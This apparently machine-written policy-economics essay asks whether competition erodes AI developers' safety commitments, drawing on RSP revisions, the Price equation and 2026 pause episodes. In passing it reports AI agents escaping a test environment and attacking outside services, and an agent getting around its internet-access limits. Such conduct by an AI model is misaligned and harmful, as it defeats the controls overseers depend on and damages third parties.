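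If a cautious developer spends $1 billion a year on testing that its rivals skip, a government can also remove that disadvantage by requiring all of them to do the testing. In the essay, Amodei asks for federal rules that set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed the rules. thezvi agrees, but he thinks liability alone gives developers too little incentive to be safe.

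Such rules reward only what officials can check. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined developer couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and has a separate policy that it treats as the real one. If regulators judge developers by their paperwork, a company could gain more from writing better reports than from taking fewer risks. Shleifer is also pessimistic about regulation where enforcement is weak, and thinks governments usually fail to stop competitors from cutting costs.

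A national law also does not cover foreign developers. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he supports three bills intended to hold China back. If Chinese developers were close behind, a pause that applied only in the United States would put all American developers at the disadvantage that a single cautious company faces now. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which would let the United States pause for longer before losing it.

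## Dropping the cautious policy instead of leaving the market

An industry can become less cautious even if none of its cautious companies leave the market. A developer that finds its safety policy too expensive can rewrite the policy, much as Alchian expected managers to copy whatever had worked for others. Counting the companies at the frontier would not reveal this change.

### Separating selection from adaptation

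The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 in his work on natural selection, splits a change in average caution into selection and adaptation. In words, the change in average caution equals the covariance of caution with growth, plus the growth-weighted average change within firms, both divided by average growth. In symbols,

Δz̄ = [Cov(g, z) + E(g × Δz)] / G.

Here z is the number of weeks a developer is prepared to pause, g is its growth factor for the year, Δz is the change in its own policy, and G and z̄ are the averages of g and z. E is an average over developers, weighted by their size at the start. The covariance, E(g × z) − G × z̄, measures selection and is negative if the more cautious developers grow more slowly. The other term measures adaptation.

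Suppose three developers of equal size are prepared to pause for 12, 4 and 0 weeks, and grow by factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their average caution is 5.33 weeks and their average growth factor is 1. If nobody changes policy, the covariance is

(0.9 × 12 + 1.0 × 4 + 1.1 × 0)/3 − 5.33 = −0.40,

so selection alone lowers the average to 4.93 weeks. If the first developer also cuts its policy from 12 weeks to 3, adaptation contributes a further 0.9 × (−9)/3 = −2.70, and the average falls to 2.23. Adaptation then accounts for 87% of the fall. Selection alone would need a little over nine years to bring the average that low.

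Adaptation can also raise the average by more than selection lowers it. If the first developer keeps its policy and the third decides it would pause for 2 weeks, the average rises to 5.67, even though the most cautious developer is shrinking.

The equation does not show why a developer changed its policy. Suppose the first developer makes its cut because it is losing business to competitors, and the cut works at once, so the developer grows by a factor of 1.0 instead of 0.9. Only 0.17 weeks of the fall then count as selection and 2.90 as adaptation, although fear of selection caused the whole cut. The selection term can therefore be small even when competitive pressure is strong.

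### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can weaken its policy without shortening the pause it promises. If it promises a 12-week pause only in circumstances with a one-in-four chance of arising, its expected pause falls from 12 weeks to 3, the same cut as in the example. Anthropic has changed its written policy in roughly this way.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. During a pause or delay, its partners would keep access to older models that had already passed their safety tests.

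To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable from its own. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it might substantially loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

Anthropic gave more weight to rivals in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025. The company still promised to pause training until the required security was in place, but it wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It said that it would also acknowledge how high the total risk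 was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the general promise in February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans include its existing protections against the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons. Of the more demanding industry recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it roughly defined as those able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

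The table compares the two versions in four situations, leaving aside the emergency exception of 2023.

| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear and significant lead | Must pause or delay | Must delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals are demonstrably careful | Must pause or delay | Must delay until it matches them |
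| At least one close rival is careless | Must pause or delay | No commitment to delay |
| Nobody can tell how careful the close rivals are | Must pause or delay | No commitment to delay |

The selection argument is about the situation in the third row. The situation in the fourth may be more common, because Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one. If Anthropic has five careful rivals and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has only a 33% chance of getting it about all five.

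Anthropic can still pause in the last two situations. After readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover. This may describe its intentions accurately, but Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still have kept its word.

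People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes "significant responsibility" for the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise to pause alone.

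The 2023 version only partly supports this defence. Its emergency clause concerned an imminent global catastrophe, which is a much higher bar than a competitor with weaker safeguards. But the author is right that Anthropic could revise the policy, since its board could approve changes after consulting the company's trust. Under the old promise, Anthropic therefore had to either pause or rewrite a public document, and it rewrote the document in 2026, before keeping the promise became a burden.

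### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI updated its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this clause.

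OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will continue to "use and evolve" it. The Preparedness Framework therefore remains in force, but its 2025 wording may have changed.

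Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. By May 2025, all three developers had said in writing that their rivals' conduct might affect their own safeguards.

When good evidence about rivals is hard to get, OpenAI's clause leaves more caution in place than Anthropic's current policy, provided that OpenAI applies its four conditions strictly. OpenAI's requirements stay in place until it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay a highly capable model applies only when it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful.

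### Whether a lone pause would make AI safer

Anthropic defends its new policy on safety grounds. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argues that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which may require access to the most capable models.

Suppose a developer is about to finish a dangerous system. If it goes ahead without adequate safeguards, there is a 6% chance of catastrophe. If it pauses to add them and still finishes first, the chance falls to 2%, but if a careless rival finishes first, the chance is 10%. The pause makes the world safer only if the rival has less than a 50% chance of overtaking, since

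2% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.5 = 6%.

This calculation assumes that whichever developer finishes first prevents the other's system from being a danger. If the rival will build its system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 15.4% if the careful developer goes ahead without safeguards and 11.8% if it pauses to add them. The pause then helps no matter who finishes first. The defence therefore depends on what a careful developer could do with its lead. It might use its system to protect people against the rival's, or persuade a government to stop the rival. If it could do neither, its lead would matter much less.

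The argument in Anthropic's 2025 footnote that its models would add little to the total risk is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model gains little from a second model that is no better. But two systems that could each escape human control are separate dangers. If a rival's system carries a 10% risk and Anthropic's carries an independent 4% risk, the total is 13.6%, so Anthropic's system adds nearly its full 4 points.

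A conditional promise can also give rivals a better reason to be careful. Under the 2026 policy, a careless rival close behind Anthropic cannot count on winning Anthropic's customers during a pause, and a rival that shows it has become careful may help lead Anthropic to commit to matching it. This works only if each company can prove to the others that its safeguards are good.

### Conditions that never come true

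A developer's conditional promise has no practical effect if the condition is never met. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does. Anthropic's first condition is therefore not met when competition is most intense, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

A promise to pause if everyone else does has a different weakness. If three developers each make this promise, they all keep their word whether all three pause or none does. Each can therefore wait indefinitely for the others without breaking its promise.

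Promising to be only as careful as the least careful rival is worse. If the developers prepared to pause for 12, 4 and 0 weeks all followed that rule, average caution would fall from 5.33 weeks to zero in one step. With the same growth factors as before, selection would account for only 0.40 weeks of that fall. One careless company would remove all the caution from the industry without taking over its rivals' business. Anthropic and OpenAI have not promised to follow such a rule, but the example shows why the wording of a condition matters.

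A developer can instead try to make the condition true. According to Axios, on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition.

A company gives up little by making such calls unless they succeed, so they are weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice. They may still be sincere, because a developer that would lose heavily by pausing alone might lose little if everyone paused. A mechanism would help most if it included an outside body that could announce when the condition had been met. Developers could then no longer claim to lack evidence about one another. The mechanism would probably also have to cover Chinese developers.

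### Competition, evidence or politics

Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0, and competition is only one of them. In the policy itself, it wrote that a "collective action problem" had driven the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) put more weight on three difficulties:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that the risk was high, and newer models appeared before slower laboratory trials had finished.
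- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest standard of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

A company with no rivals could have responded to all three difficulties by waiting. It could have assumed the worst when tests were unclear, and stayed paused until the required security existed. The difficulties explain why a pause might have been long, and competition helps explain why Anthropic would not promise a long one. Competition is only part of the explanation, because even a monopolist loses revenue while it waits, and Anthropic may also have believed that the world would lose useful products.

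The policy change also cannot be split into a percentage caused by politics and a percentage caused by competition. If the government had required every developer to meet the same standard, Anthropic's American rivals could not have gained from its pause. Without close rivals, Anthropic would have had less need for such a requirement. If removing either pressure would have been enough for Anthropic to keep its promise, each was necessary for the whole change.

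The timing suggests Anthropic acted on a forecast. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, had "not yet arisen", and that it had introduced its existing safeguards on its own at reasonable cost. This fits poorly with Shleifer's account, in which owners spend less on ethics because competition has cut their income, and with models in which firms copy a rival only after seeing it earn more. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had found affordable and attached conditions to pausing, which might become very expensive.

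Copying may still have played a part, since all three developers had included provisions about rivals in their policies by May 2025. But they also had the same competitors and dealt with the same governments, so they could have arrived at similar wording independently. The documents alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Some later changes have more to do with measurement. In version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI that automates research. If AI tools doubled the speed of progress while other obstacles halved it, the overall pace would not change, and Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. It argued that the two effects might continue to cancel out, and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define. This is a reasonable argument about evidence, but the narrower threshold could also delay when stricter commitments apply. A developer under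 pressure could weaken its policy by changing such definitions without changing the promise itself.

New evidence of danger seems to have pushed Anthropic towards caution. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explains why he no longer thinks transparency laws are enough, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a threat frontier AI posed to computer security. He calls for compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous releases, which would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

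A measure from November 2026 is better evidence of what Anthropic would do alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. If it trained four models a year, its researchers would go without the newest one for eight weeks a year, although they could still use its predecessor. Anthropic announced the measure alongside the pause in releases, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Concern about safety had grown since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so new evidence of risk probably contributed to the decision, though Anthropic also had regulators and new shareholders to impress.

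EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the speed of research. The company thought rules against releasing dangerous models might not be enough without one.

In the Price equation, the waiting period would count as adaptation towards caution and the conditions in version 3.0 as adaptation away from it. Adding them up would require judging how much a promise is worth compared with a practice. Amodei maintains that Anthropic's practice has been good, and writes in the November essay that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the record is mixed. He says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and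 sometimes has little choice.

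## What happened to AI developers that paused or held back

If competition removes cautious developers, a developer that pauses should end up worse off than if it had carried on. It should lose some customers to rivals permanently. Investors should want a larger share of the company for the same money, and researchers should leave for places where they can release what they build. Its models should also fall behind and not catch up, because a gap that closes within a few months doesn't remove a developer from the frontier. Developers have now held back often enough to check these predictions against events, although most of the pauses date from 2026 and some of their effects may be still to come.

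### Holding back before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let outsiders try only a few restricted demonstrations, starting in August 2022. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had turned down engineers who wanted to release a chatbot, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Google probably also held back to protect its reputation and its search engine, which might have lost business to a chatbot that answered questions directly. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public four months after ChatGPT's release.

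Google lost time and people by waiting. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped create LaMDA, left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring both men back. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error. Haste probably contributed to that loss as much as the earlier delay did.

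Even so, Alphabet's audited revenue rose from $283 billion in 2022 to $350 billion in 2024, and its advertising profits paid for Google to catch up. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 and released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, so it is still a frontier developer. Google lost staff as predicted, but the prediction that it would lose its place at the frontier was wrong.

The first time Anthropic held back a model, the delay was shorter. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic said it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and was now releasing it because the best public systems had nearly caught up.

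By then ChatGPT was the chatbot that most people knew. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Anthropic went on to earn most of its money from businesses that build its models into their own products, while OpenAI relied mainly on ChatGPT. Anthropic may have lost the consumer market because of the hold, though a company of its size might not have been able to serve ChatGPT's audience anyway. Its annualised revenue, an unaudited figure that projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July.

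From February to November 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. The company had almost nothing to sell at the time, so the delay put little revenue at risk.

Google and Anthropic both stopped holding back within months of ChatGPT's release. In this report's terms they adapted, so their later success shows that a developer can recover from a year or two of restraint, but not whether one could have kept its chatbot private for good and stayed at the frontier. A start-up that held back a model in 2022 and then ran out of money would also be much harder to find than these two.

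### Anthropic's four months with Mythos

In early 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model in April, on the day Anthropic announced it. In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

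This is Amodei's own estimate, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. But new models clearly matter to Anthropic's sales. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. A six-month hold would cost less than that share, because many customers would keep using the older model.

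Anthropic's prospectus allows a comparison of revenue before, during and after the hold. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and about $11.6 billion in the second.

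| Period | Revenue | Status of the figure | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts | Not yet an issue |
| January to March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | Unaudited, calculated from the half-year total | Withheld from February |
| April to June 2026 | about $11.6 billion | Unaudited, calculated from third-quarter growth | Withheld until June |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Preliminary and unaudited | After the hold |

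Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it withheld its best model for most of the time, and grew much more slowly after the hold ended. The selection claim predicts the reverse. thezvi attributes the weaker third quarter to other problems: customers disliked several of the Opus models, the newer Fable model had awkward data retention rules, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. The hold may still have contributed. If Anthropic had released Mythos in February, it could have won customers before Astra arrived, and some might have stayed.

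Capital did not become more expensive either. In late May, while the hold was in force, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). That made it more valuable than OpenAI for the first time. Anthropic's prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but about $72 billion of this came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors could exchange for shares. The charges grew, thezvi explains, because the company had become more valuable.

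Anthropic may also have kept much of the benefit of Mythos. METR found that unreleased models were helping the company's researchers. If Mythos was among them, Anthropic lost sales by holding it back, but its research continued as before.

### OpenAI's stoppages in August and September

OpenAI paused some of its work after an accident in July 2026. Its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately barred frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then lifted the ban one workload at a time. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which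 a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

The two weeks were part of a longer disruption whose dates are unclear. Axios reported on 30 July that Altman had spoken of pausing training, so some of the stoppage had begun by then. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had started or when it would end. OpenAI's head of safety told another outlet that things were still very far from normal.

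Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout. Even so, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only cost it quantified was monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour, which needs about 20% as much computing power as running them. This expense could matter more in the long run than the two lost weeks, because it recurs every year and grows with the amount of work the models do. It would put OpenAI at a disadvantage only against rivals that monitor less.

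OpenAI's sales do not seem to have suffered. It launched Astra in early September, and within days demand exceeded what the company could serve. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. A company that turns customers away for lack of chips loses less by pausing training than one with idle chips, if it can use the freed chips to serve customers.

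OpenAI paused again later in September, for 11 days and on a larger scale. An agent in a training run had got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. In a November post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said that this had come at a "real competitive cost", but gave no figure. OpenAI had a reason to stress the loss, because it was arguing in the post for shared industry standards, and that argument is stronger if a company loses a lot by pausing alone.

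At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra 6.1 is the 2026 case that best fits the claim that markets weed out cautious developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and in late October thezvi considered it clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released Astra 6.2. He expected Anthropic to have an impressive fourth quarter. If OpenAI had released 6.1 in October, Opus 5.5 would have faced a newer competitor. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how good 6.1 was, and releasing a model that exceeds its authority might also have lost OpenAI customers. OpenAI is private and doesn't publish regular accounts, so outsiders can't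 check whether holding back 6.1 reduced its revenue.

Google lost engineers who wanted to release more, whereas at OpenAI some staff pressed for more caution. Siddiqui lists resignations and warnings from former researchers among the events that led OpenAI to consider slowing down.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic's current safety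 policy did not include a general commitment to stop.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

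Moving researchers could harm Anthropic more than postponing the date. If they stay in their new jobs, capabilities work will still be slower after January, and a lower growth rate does lasting damage, unlike a single delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He put the lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

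None of this has affected customers yet. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it is holding some newer models back from general release until it can detect misuse better. The delayed model would have needed months of training and testing before release, so it could not have led to lost sales before 2027. Its rival Google kept launching products in the meantime, releasing Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November.

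### What investors made of the delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. They had closed at $91.88 the previous trading day, below the $97.17 they reached on their first day but above the offering price of $83.

The day's gain is not good evidence of how investors judge caution, because MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many investment funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Those funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the day's gain came later, closer to when the funds had to buy. Other traders often buy ahead of such purchases, so the morning's gain may not have been a response to the essay either.

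Anyone who had read the prospectus closely already knew about the delay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had disclosed on 26 October that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Anthropic also warned in the prospectus, Yeni Şafak reports, that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. On 30 November investors learned how long the delay was and how prominently Amodei intended to talk about it.

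The true cost of a six-week delay could easily be too small to detect in Anthropic's share price. If the delay only postpones all of the company's future profits by six weeks, and investors want a return of 10% a year, the company is worth about 1.1% less, or roughly $1 a share. The price moved more than fourteen times as much on 30 November. The cost would be higher if rivals used the six weeks to take customers permanently, but investors do not yet know whether that will happen.

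The offering is somewhat better evidence. Investors paid more for the shares than Anthropic had first asked, three weeks after the prospectus disclosed the delay. They may have overlooked the disclosure, since CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says the risk section takes up nearly a third of the document, but the large investors who buy most of the shares in an offering employ people to read prospectuses.

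Investors had become less enthusiastic about Anthropic before they heard of the delay. Yeni Şafak reports that the company's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, and links the fall to slower growth and collapsing prices for AI. Someone who looked only at the valuation and the date of the delay might have blamed the fall on caution.

### Comparisons without a control group

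To measure how much a pause sets a company back, we would need to know how the same company would have done without it. A rival that carried on as normal would be a rough substitute, but in 2026 the main rivals also had problems. OpenAI's August pause fell in the quarter when Anthropic's models were unpopular. When Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, OpenAI had recently lost 11 days and shelved a model. OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days, compared with at least 42 for Anthropic. On these figures, if each day of pause set both companies back equally, Anthropic would have lost only 17 days relative to OpenAI. This is a rough guide because the two companies stopped different kinds of work.

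RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks the similarity reflects Anthropic's strategy. He argues that a company that wants to develop AI safely before someone careless does should move neither too fast nor more slowly than everyone else, and that OpenAI had already slowed down by about as much. If he is right, Anthropic's delay is closer to matching a rival's pause than to pausing alone, so the selection claim predicts little harm from it.

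Ordinary swings in revenue could also make a large effect hard to detect. Suppose a six-week delay pushes back all of Anthropic's later revenue growth by six weeks. At third-quarter growth of 45%, revenue in each later quarter would be about 16% lower than without the delay, a loss of about $2.7 billion a quarter on sales of $16.8 billion. But when Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% to 45%, its revenue ended up 41% lower than if the earlier pace had continued, and that larger gap can be explained without a pause.

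Prices changed at the same time. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. A developer's revenue can therefore fall even while customers use its models more.

Market share figures have a similar problem. Vercel, a platform that many software developers use, reported that open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Vercel's data also show that Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Open models are much cheaper, so they can handle most of the text while earning little of the revenue. Their growing share of traffic is therefore not enough to show that demand for companies such as Anthropic has collapsed. Vercel's customers are also not typical of AI users.

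The developers that pause may already be unusually strong. Anthropic withheld Mythos when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead, and it delayed pretraining while preparing for the largest share offering on record. A struggling developer might not risk a pause. If only strong companies pause, they will tend to do well afterwards even if pausing harms them.

All the pauses in 2026 lasted between eleven days and about four months. Under the theory of market selection, a single delay of this length should not drive a rich company out of business, so the survival of Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with the theory whether or not markets weed out cautious developers. A company that stopped for a year while its rivals carried on would be a much more informative test.

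### Whether anyone can check

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. METR, which might have been able to check, ended its assessment of the company on 29 October.

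Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests how a developer could announce a pause without losing anything by it. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models, it might have spent the next six weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The prospectus is another reason to believe that Anthropic delayed something, since a company can be sued for making false statements to investors. Tech Trenches accepts this, but the risk of a lawsuit only supports the claim that a delay happened and does not show how much Anthropic lost by it.

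The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with arms control. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. Training an AI model is similarly hard to detect, because a data centre training a new model looks from outside just like one answering questions.

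OpenAI has offered a partial remedy. It plans to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p).

Here N is the number of words in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice models predict fragments of words.) A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If a developer stopped pretraining, its best perplexity should stop falling, and outsiders could see this in the figures.

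This would miss some kinds of progress. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, so the pause might not have shown up in the figures. OpenAI also calculates the figures with its own private code, so nobody else can verify them.

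Tech Trenches goes further and suggests that warnings of danger serve as marketing. It lists Anthropic's statements about risk in 2026 and finds a product launch or a financing event near each one. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many such events. The post mentions a model release on 22 September, the prospectus on 26 October, more releases on 9 November and the listing on 19 November. Only five days between 8 September and the end of November were more than two weeks from all of these, so a statement on a random date in that period would almost certainly have fallen near one too.

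Rivals, like critics, have difficulty checking whether a developer has paused. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A developer that can't prove it has paused is therefore unlikely to persuade rivals to slow down too.

### Whether a slowdown helps the largest companies

In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports some critics' concern that a slowdown could entrench the leading companies just as many others are trying to catch up. The New Indian Express connects this with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. If investors agree with these critics, Anthropic's shares might have risen on 30 November partly because Amodei's essay called for new laws.

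The argument does not apply to the pauses that have happened. When Anthropic delays its model and nobody else has to, its competitors get six weeks to gain on it. Even a joint pause by the leading companies would help smaller developers catch up if they were free to keep working.

It is more convincing as an objection to the rules Amodei wants. He proposes compulsory testing, outside evaluators placed in each company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build the next one. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford all this, while a new competitor would pay about the same with a fraction of the money. The law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so a small company would start paying only as it got close, when it would also be spending most heavily on training.

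The waiting period could still set the leaders back more than their pursuers. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the wait delayed the leaders' next generation by its full length, a developer four months behind could close half to three-quarters of the gap before the law applied to it. An American law might not bind Moonshot, a Chinese developer that already sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.
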